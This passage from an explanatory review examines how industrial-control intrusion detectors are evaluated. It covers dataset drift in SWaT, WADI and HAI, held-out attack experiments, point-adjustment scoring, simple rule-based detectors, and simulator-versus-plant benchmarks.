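If Turrin and colleagues had applied the p-value condition to the full recordings, a sensor would have needed a D below about 0.003 to pass. So many WADI sensors passed that most results probably depended on the 0.20 limit instead. This makes the counts more useful, because a D of 0.20 is a difference of some practical size.

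The first row is the most striking, because 19 of the 25 sensors changed within 11 days. A high D doesn't always lead to false alarms, though. A detector that checks the mass balance wouldn't flag a new tank level, however large its D. A low D doesn't rule out false alarms either, because D compares one sensor at a time. If a pump starts to deliver less water at the same speed, the distributions of pump speed and flow could each stay the same while the relation between them changes.

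A sensor's distribution can also change just because the plant spends more time in some operating states than before. To check for this, Turrin and colleagues defined a state as a combination of actuator positions, such as one pump on and two off, and compared the sensors within each state. Only about 53% of the states in SWaT's test days also occurred in the training week. Within the shared states, no SWaT sensor passed the comparison, and only 18 of WADI's 84 sensors did.

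This suggests that the sensor readings changed even when the actuators were in the same positions, but the method exaggerates the change. It averages D over all shared states and gives a state that lasted seconds the same weight as one that lasted hours. With ten independent readings on each side, D averages about 0.34 even if nothing has changed, which is above the limit.

The 2015 recording shares almost no states with any later SWaT release. Turrin and colleagues suggest that iTrust introduced a new actuator value, "2", after the first release, or changed the control logic. The new value can't be the whole explanation, because Abdelaty and colleagues found pump P102 with the value 2 in the 2015 test data. A change of format could also contribute, because a program that compares two releases finds no states in common if they store the same pump position in different ways. According to iTrust,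 some fields in a 2019 release contained long text strings, which it later replaced with "Active" or "Inactive".

### What the owners of WADI and HAI changed

WADI has 123 sensors and actuators, and its main recording covers 14 normal days and two days with 15 attacks. Abdelaty and colleagues report that one of its flow sensors read up to 2.3 cubic metres an hour in training and up to 3.3 on the test days. In late 2019 the owners removed readings from the training data for certain periods when the plant had been unstable, according to iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*. The same update corrected the dates of the attacks.

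Turrin and colleagues count about 35% fewer rows in the new version, yet 80 of the 84 sensors passed the comparison between the old and new training data. Removing the rows therefore had little effect on most sensors taken one at a time. It could matter more for a detector that learns sequences, because a detector trained on the old file learns to treat unstable operation as normal.

In December 2023, iTrust ran SWaT and WADI for 105 hours without attacks. For the first five hours, each testbed ran in its own closed loop, and for the other 100 they ran in what iTrust calls CrossOver mode. Staff set the flow to one of WADI's consumer tanks to zero to avoid triggering a faulty sensor. Without the note explaining this, an analyst with the older data might mistake the zero flow for a closed valve or an attack on the water supply.

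HAI is a South Korean testbed that connects a boiler, a turbine and a water-treatment rig to a simulator of power generation. Between the releases of July 2020 and March 2021, its owners rescaled eight of the signals that pass between the simulator and the equipment, so that each would influence the other more strongly (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2021, *Two ICS Security Datasets and Anomaly Detection Contest*). They then had to retune the controllers to keep the process stable. As a result, readings follow a different course when a controller corrects a deviation, so a detector that learned the old response could raise alarms on the new one.

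The newer HAI data also include planned changes in normal operation. A scheduler altered the setpoints for pressure, level, flow and temperature at ten times during the day. Shin and colleagues added setpoints to the recorded variables, so a detector can learn how the readings follow them.

*A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) found that almost no paper on SWaT said which version of the dataset it used. iTrust's *Summary of available datasets* now lists SWaT releases up to A12, from March 2026, so two published scores on SWaT may come from quite different normal data.

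The release dates can't show how often a working plant changes. Testbed owners add devices or alter signals for their research, whereas a water company has to meet demand, replace worn parts and keep the supply running. A utility's plant might change less or much more than SWaT did between 2015 and 2020.

Testbeds also can't show who would know about a change in a working plant. The HAI team made the changes, recorded the data and wrote the explanation, but the people who maintain a plant's detector may not have access to the control logic. Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025), in *SRLR*, write from experience with several state-owned companies whose policies forbid sharing controller code even with security vendors under contract. Some of the code belongs to equipment suppliers, and the plant owners can't see it either. Even testbed records can be incomplete. iTrust's notes on the 2015 data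 give no reason for the fall in AIT201.

### Process labels and a language-model detector

*On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (Lenz, Raab et al., 2026) describes an attempt at RWTH Aachen University to build one detector for both the physical process and the network. The team began with process mining, which learns the usual order of events. Process mining needs discrete events, so they had to turn continuous readings into labels such as "low", "medium" and "high".

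The best way to draw the boundaries depended on the measure of success. Quantiles, which put equal numbers of training readings under each label, gave an accuracy of 0.77 because most of the data were normal, but their recall was 0.00 to two decimal places, meaning the detector found almost none of the attack data. Two methods that look for natural groups in the readings had recalls of 0.15 and 0.16. Lenz and colleagues point out that this comparison required labelled attacks, which a plant owner wouldn't have.

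Such labels also become outdated when the process changes. For the 500 mm tank, quantiles would put the boundaries at about 496 and 504 mm, with a third of the readings under each label. After the setpoint rises to 515 mm, about 86% of readings are labeled "high", and the process-mining model receives long runs of a label that used to alternate with the others.

Lenz and colleagues next tried a large language model on SWaT to avoid setting parameters by hand. Monitoring the whole plant took more memory than their 96 GB cluster node had, so they monitored one stage at a time. The detector raised alarms almost constantly, which made the attacks impossible to pick out, except in stage 5 (reverse osmosis), where the readings vary comparatively little.

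The constant alarms may come from ordinary variation, the shifts that Turrin and colleagues measured, or both. Lenz and colleagues blame ordinary variation, but they ran no test to separate the two causes. They also don't name the language model or report error rates, so the trial is weak evidence about language models in general. They could not tell why the model raised any particular alarm, which would make it hard for a plant operator to decide whether to act on one.

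### Network timing when the process stays the same

Some detectors monitor the time between network packets, because controllers usually send them at regular intervals. To see what a new network does to these intervals, Lenz and colleagues built a simulation in which they could replace the wired connection with a wireless one and leave the process as it was. They measured three links, with these averages and standard deviations in milliseconds:

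| Connection | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired | 46.06 (0.37) | 46.06 (0.37) | 100.00 (0.02) |
| Wireless, perfect conditions | 46.06 (0.37) | 46.06 (0.37) | 100 (0.12) |
| Wireless, heavy disturbance | 45.97 (1.47) | 45.97 (1.56) | 100 (0.67) |

The averages hardly change. Under disturbance, the spread on the first two links rises about fourfold, from under 0.5 ms to over 1.4 ms. The spread on link 3 is lower, at 0.67 ms, but still more than 30 times the wired value.

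In its April 2026 article on the study, *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*, Help Net Security concluded that this is enough to cause false alarms in deployed systems. Lenz and colleagues say only that it can cause them, and they publish no alarm counts. A rough calculation supports the concern, at least for a detector that checks each interval separately. If the detector learned limits of three standard deviations on the wired network, and the intervals follow a bell curve, about 45% of intervals on link 1 would fall outside the limits under disturbance. On link 3, more than half would fall outside them even in perfect wireless conditions. A detector that averages many intervals would raise fewer alarms, because the averages barely change.

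Training during a disturbance can instead make the detector miss attacks. The limits on link 1 would be about 4.4 ms either side of the average, so once the channel clears, an attacker could delay every packet by 3 ms, eight times the wired standard deviation, and hardly ever set off an alarm.

An attacker may have caused the radio noise. A companion paper by Lenz, Michaelides and colleagues (2026), *Security Implications of 5G Communication in Industrial Systems*, demonstrates jamming on 5G channels. Maintainers who trace a burst of timing alarms to a noisy channel would still have to find the source of the noise.

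## Experiments with attacks the detector has not seen

In 2022, Kus and colleagues tested whether attack-trained classifiers can detect types of attack left out of their training data.

### Holding out whole types of attack

The experiments used the miniature gas pipeline dataset, which was later used to measure how many attack examples a classifier needs. The pipeline has one pressure sensor and two actuators (a pump and a solenoid valve). The dataset contains 274,628 network packets and 35 attack types in seven categories, including false sensor readings, malicious commands, denial of service and reconnaissance.

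Kus and colleagues tested a random forest, a support vector machine and a BLSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in both directions. They chose these because the code was public and an earlier study had reproduced the published results. They also requested the code for detectors from four other papers and got one reply, a refusal. When they rebuilt those detectors, they couldn't reproduce the reported scores.

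They first divided the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated the parts. Then they repeated the procedure with one attack category missing, moving all of its packets from the training data to the test data. They did the same for each of the 35 individual types. The table gives some of the results for whole categories, as the share of attack packets that the classifier flagged:

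| Category | Classifier | Category in training | Category held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that change a parameter, such as a setpoint | Random forest | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| Commands that change a device's state | BLSTM | 90.3% | 6.3% |
| Denial of service | Random forest | 96.7% | Under 30% |
| Reconnaissance | Support vector machine | About 98% | 28.4% |
| Misused function codes | Random forest | About 100% | 100% |

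The abstract gives the lowest detection rate as 3.2%, but the results section gives the 2.2% shown here. With either figure, the share of malicious parameter commands that the random forest detected fell from nearly all to almost none. This category includes false setpoints, the attacks most easily mistaken for a plant operator's legitimate change.

Class imbalance doesn't explain the drop, because it should have lowered recall for the other categories too. When Kus and colleagues left out the parameter commands, the random forest's recall for denial of service fell only from 96.7% to 95.0%. The BLSTM was less stable, and its recall for state commands fell by nearly 10 points when a different category was missing.

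Kus and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had mostly learned signatures of particular attacks and detected a held-out attack when it resembled one still in training. To check this, they also trained each classifier on one attack category at a time. A random forest trained only on the simpler kind of false pressure reading detected 55.0% of the more complex kind. Adding the five other categories to the training data, with the complex kind still held out, raised this only to 55.8%.

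Similarity also explains the last row of the table. Function codes tell a device which operation to perform. The attacks in this category use codes that never occur in normal traffic, and the reconnaissance attacks, which were still in the training data, do too. The classifier could therefore learn which codes are normal, and this is some evidence that it learned more than signatures.

Holding out a single attack type was often a much easier test. Most parameter attacks remained detectable because they come in pairs that manipulate the same value, and the other attack in the pair was still in the training data. But recall dropped sharply in all three classifiers for one false-reading attack, which mostly sent pressures within the normal range, such as 7.52. Two similar attacks sent values such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, although the dataset gives all three attacks the same description.

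This 2022 result covers only three classifiers on one small testbed. Sobonski and Roedig (2024), in *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods*, are more optimistic about training data. On a simulated autoclave, a heated pressure vessel used in manufacturing, they found that simple methods performed very well and didn't need many attack examples. But a detector that needs only a few examples of an attack may still miss an attack for which it has none. They also found that fluctuating environmental conditions made detection considerably harder.

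### Choices that fit a normal-only detector to the test

Developers can also fit a normal-only detector to the test attacks through the settings they choose. Kravchik and Shabtai report their choices in enough detail to show how this happens.

The alarm threshold and alarm delay were set properly, using the lowest combination that kept false alarms on the validation data within a preset limit. Other settings, however, depended on the test data.

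One of their detectors uses PCA on several consecutive readings at once. They tried windows of one to ten readings and calculated the F1-score for each:

| Window | SWaT | WADI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reading | 0.817 | 0.540 | 0.875 |
| 7 readings | 0.879 | 0.670 | 0.600 |
| 8 readings | 0.855 | 0.683 | 0.566 |
| 10 readings | 0.876 | 0.664 | 0.479 |

For SWaT, they report a score of 0.879 with a window of seven readings, compared with 0.873 for their best neural network. Using seven readings instead of one changed the score by about ten times that difference. A plant owner without recorded attacks couldn't have known which window to choose, and using the best SWaT window on BATADAL would have lowered the score by 0.27. Part of the mismatch comes from the sampling rate, since seven readings cover 35 seconds in their SWaT data and seven hours in BATADAL.

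In a second method, Kravchik and Shabtai scaled each residual by its mean and standard deviation. On SWaT, calculating both statistics from the test data gave better results than calculating them from the training data. They explain that this compensates for drift, and the improvement was one of the signs that led them to look for drift in SWaT. A deployed detector could update the statistics as new readings arrive, but on the first day it couldn't use averages from the next four days.

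They also removed variables whose distributions differed too much between training and test data, including twelve from WADI. This prevents false alarms, but it requires data from the period the detector is supposed to monitor. If the comparison includes the attack periods, developers might drop a sensor because an attack changed its readings.

In the 500 mm tank, removing the level reading would eliminate the 96 daily false alarms after the setpoint change and improve the published false-alarm rate. It would also remove the most direct evidence that someone was draining the tank, and an attacker could exploit the unmonitored level.

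Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that developers who have only training data instead compare its first half with its second. This comparison can only find variables that have already started to shift. They also recommend checking the variables regularly during operation and retraining the detector if they change significantly.

### Point adjustment

The scoring method can make a detector look far better than it is. Point adjustment, a common rule for scoring detectors on time series, counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. The rationale is that one alarm may be enough to make a plant operator investigate.

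Suppose an attack on the tank lasts from the fourth to the ninth of ten readings, and the detector raises one false alarm and one correct alarm:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | | | | × | × | × | × | × | × | |
| Alarms | | × | | | | | × | | | |
| Alarms after adjustment | | × | | × | × | × | × | × | × | |

Without adjustment, the detector has one true positive, one false positive and five missed readings. Its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/6 and its F1-score is 0.25. After adjustment it has six true positives, one false positive and no misses, so precision rises to 6/7, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.92.

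Point adjustment counts the correct alarm six times but the false alarm only once. Event-wise scoring counts each alarm once, so one detected attack and one false alarm give an F1-score of 0.67. According to *TimeSeriesBench* (2024), event-wise scoring prevents long anomalies from inflating scores as they do under point adjustment, but it ignores how long each anomaly lasts.

With longer attacks, even random guessing gets an excellent score. Suppose 100,000 readings contain ten attacks of 1,200 readings each (20 minutes at one reading a second). A program that flags one reading in 200 at random will raise about 440 false alarms and 60 correct ones. Without adjustment, its F1-score is about 0.01. But the chance that it misses all 1,200 readings of an attack is 0.995¹²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so it almost certainly gets credit for all ten attacks, and its adjusted F1-score is about 0.98.

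According to Lyu's *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026), Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that point adjustment gives random anomaly scores a near-perfect F1. A published F1 above 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report whether they used the adjustment.

Several modified rules reward guessing less. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes one that adjusts an attack only if the detector flags at least K% of it, and another that requires an alarm within the attack's first k readings. In the ten-reading example, the detector flags 17% of the attack, starting at the attack's fourth reading, so it would get no credit with K = 20 or k = 3. The same survey suggests calculating precision before the adjustment. The random program's precision would then be 12%, equal to the share of attack readings in the data.

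Another remedy is to subtract what guessing would earn. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) borrows this correction from research on clustering:

Adjusted score = (V − E) / (V_max − E)

V is the detector's score, E is the expected score of a random detector, and V_max is the best possible score. If a random detector has an expected score of 0.98, a detector that scores 0.99 gets 0.5 after the correction, and one that scores 0.98 gets zero.

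Lyu tested whether random detectors can also score well on the newer measures, using six general benchmarks that do not include SWaT or WADI. Random detectors rarely did so in a single attempt. On affiliation-F1, which accounts for how close in time alarms are to an anomaly, a random detector reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the data series.

The result changed when Lyu kept the best of several random attempts. With three attempts, the random detector reached that level on more than a quarter of the series, and with 41 attempts, it did so on 98%. Keeping the best attempt had much less effect on measures that use precision and recall, and on the K% rule. Developers who try 41 settings on the test set and publish the best one benefit from the same kind of luck, even if their detector is somewhat better than chance.

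### Very simple detectors

If the benchmark attacks are easy to detect, a high score says little about how a detector would handle a subtle one, even with sound scoring. Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022), in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, tested how far four very basic rules could get. All four learn from normal data and treat each sensor or actuator separately:

- MinMax raises an alarm when a value leaves the range seen in training.
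- Gradient does so when a value rises or falls faster than in training.
- Steadytime checks whether a value stays constant for too long or too short a time.
- Histogram counts how often each value occurs within a window.

Each rule widens its learned limits by half the training range on each side. In the 500 mm tank, a week of readings would run from about 460 to 540 mm, so MinMax would allow roughly 420 to 580 mm. Raising the setpoint to 515 mm would cause no false alarms, but MinMax would also miss an attack that lowered the level by 30 mm.

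On SWaT, MinMax alone detected 23 of 36 attacks, Gradient alone detected 25, and the four rules together detected 27. Wolsing and colleagues collected published results for twelve complex detectors, most of them neural networks. These detectors found 25.0 attacks on average and 32 at best. The difference between 27 and 25 could be chance, because if the 36 attacks were a random sample, the standard error of the 27 would be about 2.6.

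They then ran three complex detectors themselves and repeated the comparison on other testbeds, including WDT, another water-distribution rig:

| Testbed | Attacks detected by the four rules | Best of three complex detectors |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 75% | 72% |
| WADI | 64% | 57% |
| WDT | 22% | 18% |
| HAI | 86% | 70% |

The SWaT result is an imperfect test of unseen attacks, because Wolsing and colleagues took inspiration for their rules from attack patterns in the datasets and illustrated those patterns with SWaT. Of SWaT's 51 sensors and actuators, they also left out seven whose behaviour had changed since training. The results on the other testbeds are more persuasive, because Wolsing and colleagues transferred the rules without adjusting any settings by hand. The complex detectors needed extensive manual work to transfer, and their original developers might have configured them better.

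Many of the attacks were conspicuous because they pushed a reading outside its usual range, held it constant or changed it abruptly. A benchmark full of such attacks can't show whether a neural network is better at finding subtle ones, such as a slow drain too small to distinguish from ordinary meter error. Wolsing and colleagues leave open whether their rules did well because the datasets are easy or because simple rules are enough in general.

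They point out that a real attack can be just as conspicuous. In their example, an intruder reportedly set the sodium hydroxide concentration at a Florida water plant to about 100 times its usual value. A simple range check could have caught that change, so a complex detector should at least have to outperform such a check.

The same experiment shows that scoring each reading separately can also underrate a good detector. Gradient found 25 SWaT attacks but had an F1-score of only 0.01, because its alarms last only a moment, at the beginning or end of an attack, and leave nearly all of the attack readings unflagged.

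### The case for keeping attack-trained classifiers

A classifier that misses new attacks can still be useful, because an attacker may repeat an old one. Plant operators who know how an earlier intrusion worked have good reason to look for it again, just as office networks use signatures of known malware.

The gas pipeline results support this. When the classifiers had seen a category of attack in training, they usually detected more than 90% of the attacks in it. They also recognised many variants, since leaving a single attack type out of training often made little difference if a similar one remained. Detectors trained only on normal data generally perform worse, so replacing the classifiers with them would lose some of this performance.

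Specialised classifiers may also add few false alarms. The random forest correctly classified 99.8% of normal packets when trained on all attacks, and 100% after rounding when trained on a single category. For a tank with one reading a minute, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would mean almost three false alarms a day. A classifier for one known attack could therefore run alongside a detector trained only on normal data without adding much to the operator's work, at least while normal operation stays the same.

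There is less direct evidence for combining attack-trained classifiers with models trained only on normal data. Wolsing (2026), in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, reports that combining several detectors improved detection and reduced false alarms. The idea grew out of work by Kus and colleagues, who first studied combinations of attack-trained classifiers, and the later work extended the approach to anomaly detectors. This supports combining detectors in general more than it supports pairing these two kinds.

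Combining a classifier with a normal-only detector can also leave some attacks undetected. If an intruder makes a new kind of setpoint change that stays within the normal range, the classifier's training data has no example of it and the normal-only detector has no unusual values to flag. Adding more known attacks to the training data would help only if one of them resembled the new one.

### A sound test protocol

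A better test starts by splitting the data by time. With a year of readings from the tank, developers could train on January to June, set the threshold on July and August, and test on the rest. If they shuffled the readings first, many validation readings would have a near-identical neighbour in the training data, so the model's errors would look too small and the threshold would be too low for later operation. Splitting by time also leaves any autumn changes in the test data, where they can cause false alarms as they would in the plant.

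For a classifier trained on attacks, developers should group the attacks by the value they manipulate and hold out a whole group. The gas pipeline results show that holding out a single type isn't enough, because another setpoint attack in the training data can help the classifier recognize the one held out. For a detector trained only on normal data, developers can use one group of attacks to choose the window and variables, then test the finished detector on another group they haven't looked at.

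Researchers should set the detector's threshold using only normal data, at a false-alarm rate the control room can tolerate, and choose the variables without looking at the test period. If a sensor later shifts and causes false alarms, the results should include those alarms.

Scoring should then count events. An attack counts as detected if an alarm starts within a time limit that would still let the operator act, and a continuous false alarm counts once. Under these rules, an alarm that never stops would detect every attack and count as only one false alarm. One complex detector in the comparison by Wolsing and colleagues came close to this on HAI, where it found 70% of attacks but classified only 32% of readings correctly. Developers should therefore also report how much time the detector spent in alarm.

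Developers also need a rule for the period after an attack, when the plant is still recovering. Wolsing and colleagues found that MinMax kept raising alarms during recovery because the readings were still abnormal, but these alarms counted as false under the dataset's labels. Developers could exclude recovery periods or score them separately, as long as they decide before seeing the results.

Developers should score a random detector the same way as their own, as a control. In the example with 100,000 readings, the random detector would find all ten attacks, but its 440 false alarms would lower its event-based F1-score to about 0.04. Developers should also state how many versions of their detector they tried on the test data, since three random attempts were enough to distort one of the newer measures in Lyu's experiment.

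## Experiments comparing simulated processes with real plants

Researchers also test detectors on computer simulations, where they can cause faults that would damage a real plant. The best known is the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993. It models a chemical plant with a reactor, a condenser and a separator, and researchers use it by default to test new detectors for chemical processes. If scores on it don't predict performance on real equipment, much of the published evidence for these detectors is weaker than it looks.

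### High scores on the simulator

*Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 neural-network methods on 20 types of simulated fault. All 27 had F1-scores above 0.90, including an untrained reconstruction network used as a control. The control scored 0.9333, and seven trained methods had the same score to four decimal places.

A detector that flags every reading has an F1-score of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of readings that are faulty. If seven eighths of the readings are faulty, the score is 0.9333, so these eight methods may have flagged every reading. Hartung and colleagues also chose each method's settings on one part of the test data and scored it on other parts, so the settings may have suited the particular faults in the benchmark. They expected real plant data to be considerably harder.

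### Thirty methods on a distillation plant

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) tested that expectation with 26 neural and four simpler methods. It used data from the simulator and from a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich's campus in Straubing. *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) had already published the plant data. All of the real data came from this one plant, which ran on three different liquids, although Blakely describes it as coming from two pilot plants. The faults included clogging, overheating, broken instruments and operating errors. Some happened by themselves, and staff caused others on purpose.

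| Data | Average F1 | Best F1 | Average area under the precision–recall curve | Faulty share of test readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.906 | Not given |
| Plant, water | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.216 | 25% |
| Plant, butanol and water | 0.538 | 0.624 | 0.376 | 41% |
| Plant, an ether mixture | 0.629 | 0.718 | 0.491 | 36% |

The area under the precision–recall curve summarises a detector's precision over all possible thresholds. In the ordinary version of this metric, random guessing gets a score equal to the share of the data that is faulty. The average scores for water and for butanol are both below that level, but the comparison is rough because Hartung and colleagues used a version that compares whole stretches of alarms with whole stretches of faults.

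Part of the gap between simulator and plant may come from the scoring. Simulated faults last for nearly the whole test run, so even a poor detector gets a high score. On the plant, most readings are normal, so false alarms lower precision more.

Hartung and colleagues give three physical reasons for the rest of the gap. Faults on the simulator begin as sudden steps, while clogging in the plant develops gradually. The plant's sensors are 5 to 20 times as noisy as the simulator's. The plant's controllers also hide faults by compensating for them. If the 500 mm tank springs a leak, for example, the controller speeds up the pump and the level stays at 500 mm, so only the pump speed and the flow readings reveal the leak. These explanations are plausible, but Hartung and colleagues didn't vary the three factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

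An earlier experiment on the same plant shows how much the test procedure affects scores. *Benchmarking Deep Anomaly Detection on Real Process Data of a Continuous Distillation Process* (Muraleedharan, Hartung et al., 2024) tested 22 methods on water data. The hybrid network MTAD-GAT scored highest, at 0.911, although it had come 21st of the 22 on the simulator. In the 2026 benchmark it scored 0.478 on water, a larger fall than the average from simulator to plant. The group had changed the scoring and the selection of data between the two benchmarks. The 2024 training data had no anomalies, whereas about 20% of the 2026 training readings for water were anomalous.

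The methods also ranked differently on the simulator and the real plant. In the full results, *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) lists a forecasting network that came 28th of 30 on the simulator, first on the plant's water and butanol data, and 28th again on its ether mixture. A rank correlation is 1 if two orders agree exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between the simulator's F1 ranking and the plant's works out at 0.08 for water, 0.00 for butanol and 0.45 for the ether mixture. Some of the change in ranking is probably noise, because 16 of the methods have water scores within 0.01 of each other.

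### Scaling one disturbance to two processes

Hartung and colleagues tested one set of faults on the simulator and a different set on the plant, so the faults and the data changed together. In a preprint of October 2026, Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, used the same disturbances on both the Tennessee Eastman simulator, which has 53 channels of data, and a sodium test loop with 143, a real facility for experiments on heat and flow. He designed the disturbances to resemble attacks. An earlier presentation of the project, *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Blakely, 2026), describes the loop's record as 134 days of readings from February to June 2025.

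Blakely added nine kinds of disturbance to records of normal operation, including slow sensor drift, an oscillating flow, a replay of old readings, and small setpoint changes that could be mistaken for an operator's. Seven run on both processes, and the other two need equipment that the simulator lacks.

Each disturbance is defined by roles, such as a flow to oscillate and a pressure that should respond to it, and a separate file for each process assigns instruments to the roles. The size of the disturbance depends on the range each channel normally occupies. If a channel's range starts at ℓ and has width S, the disturbance draws a value

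x = ℓ + S b

where b is a random number between 0 and 1. Four severity tiers differ in how b is distributed. Suppose the 500 mm tank has a permitted range of 400 to 600 mm and a normal standard deviation of 10 mm. The tiers would then look like this:

| Tier | Standard deviation of the drawn level | Where the draws fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 mm | Where the level normally is |
| 2 | 33 mm, a sixth of the range | Often far from normal, but always inside the range |
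| 3 | 75 mm | Mostly near 400 or 600 mm |
| 4 | 149 mm | Mostly near 300 or 700 mm, the ends of a widened range |

On a pressure sensor with a range of 2 to 4 bar, the second tier would have a standard deviation of a third of a bar. The same rule applies to both instruments, but the disturbance may be easier to detect on one than on the other. In the tank, the second tier varies 3.3 times as much as normal readings. If the pressure normally varied by 15% of its range, that ratio would be only 1.1. Blakely acknowledges that the size of each disturbance depends on the process's range, so this could explain some of the difference in detection between the two processes.

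He concentrates on the second tier because its values never leave the permitted range, so they never trigger an ordinary limit alarm. In his main results, he also clipped fourth-tier values to that range.

### Detection at three false alarms a day

Before seeing any results, Blakely set a false-alarm limit of 0.1% of decisions. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so this limit allows about three false alarms a day, while a limit of 1% would allow about 29. Detectors that score a whole window of readings decide less often, so the same limit allows them fewer false alarms.

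Blakely measured detection at a fixed false-alarm limit by setting each detector's threshold so that no more than one in a thousand normal readings exceeded it, then counting the disturbed readings above it. This works only if the detector produces enough different scores. One causal method gave only about 11 distinct scores for some 11,500 normal readings, so he left it out of the results at fixed false-alarm limits.

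The table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector in each family flagged at the second tier:

| Disturbance | Simulator, classical | Plant, classical | Simulator, neural | Plant, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Setpoint changes that mimic an operator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
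| Coupled readings moved together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Loss of sensor precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Replay of old readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sensor drift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The drop is very uneven across detectors and disturbances. The oscillating flow was the only disturbance that the best classical detectors no longer detected, while the neural detectors' average score over the seven disturbances fell from 0.49 to 0.04. The dependency family's score fell from 1.00 to 0.02 on sensor drift but stayed at 1.00 on loss of precision. The classical detectors scored 1.00 on the two disturbances that could be run only on the plant.

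These figures make the classical family look better than it is, because Blakely took each family's best result for each disturbance, and the classical family has four detectors while the neural family has two. The April presentation listed only one classical detector among the eight planned, and he later added three. A plant owner wouldn't know in advance which of the four would catch the next attack. Running all four could produce as many as 12 false alarms a day, four times the budget for one detector.

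The neural detectors' figures also make them look worse than they would to a plant operator, because the figures measure the share of disturbed readings flagged, not the share of attacks noticed. For a detector that scores every reading, a rate of 0.12 during an hour-long attack means about 14 alarms in 120 readings, compared with one false alarm every eight hours in normal running, so an operator might well notice the attack. Blakely warns that a low rate doesn't mean the disturbance passed unnoticed, but he doesn't report how many attacks each detector caught.

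### Why the ranking can carry over when the rates do not

Blakely also ranked the detectors on each process, using all four tiers, and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. At the 0.1% budget, the correlation was 0.54, and about 22% of the pairs of detectors were in opposite orders. The correlation was positive at every budget he tried, with a low of 0.32 at 5%.

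A ranking depends only on which detector does better, whereas the detection rate depends on how far the scores rise above the threshold. Suppose an attack raises detector A's score by 5 standard deviations of its normal scores on the simulator, and detector B's by 4. On the plant, the normal scores scatter twice as much, so the same attack amounts to 2.5 and 2 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 0.1% budget puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the normal mean:

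| | Simulator | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 97% of attack readings flagged | 28% |
| Detector B | 82% | 14% |

A still outperforms B, but a plant owner who relied on the simulator would expect a detection rate several times too high. The choice of measure also matters. A common alternative to a fixed budget is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen attack reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. B's AUC on the plant is still 0.92, although B misses 86% of attack readings at the threshold the control room would use.

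Some of the agreement may also come from weaknesses in how detectors calculate their scores. Change-point detection, a classical method, scores how fast readings change. Adding a constant to a sensor's readings doesn't change the differences between them, so the method had an AUC of 0.50 for such an offset on the plant, no better than guessing. It was just as poor on the simulator at the first three tiers. It did slightly worse than guessing when an attack froze a sensor, because a frozen reading changes less than a normal one. PCA, which compares the values themselves, had an AUC of 1.00 on the same attack. Replaying old readings defeated every family of detectors on both processes, presumably because they are genuine normal data.

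The statistical support for the ranking result is weak. When Blakely randomly shuffled the detectors' names, about one shuffle in 41 gave a correlation as high as the average over his five budgets. With the second tier alone, the average correlation fell to 0.23, and chance would produce a value that high about 16% of the time. He therefore claims that the association is positive, but not that it is statistically significant.

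Blakely's result seems to conflict with that of Hartung and colleagues, whose detector rankings on water and butanol were practically unrelated to the simulator's. He suggests that their rankings changed because each process had its own faults. His own data give this some support, since the rankings for two different disturbances on the same process agreed less (about 0.42 on the plant and 0.48 on the simulator) than the rankings for the same disturbance on the two processes (0.60). If he is right, choosing a detector for its results on one set of attacks is riskier than choosing one for its results on another plant.

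### Neither study measured a plant changing over time

Both studies trained and tested each detector on data from the same process. The drop in scores from simulator to plant therefore doesn't measure the effect of distribution shift on a model moved from one to the other. Nor can the low plant scores show how quickly a detector trained on a plant loses accuracy as the plant changes.

Blakely's design almost completely rules out staleness, because he put the disturbances into periods that were also in the training data and set the thresholds on training data. In service, the plant can change after training, so the false-alarm rate could be well above 0.1%. Blakely says that his study doesn't measure how well detectors work on data from after the training period.

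A test closer to the problem is to train a detector in one operating mode and run it in another. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport (2025)* does this with the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, and notes that distribution shift may prevent the detector from working in the new mode. This tests a change within one plant, though the plant is still simulated.

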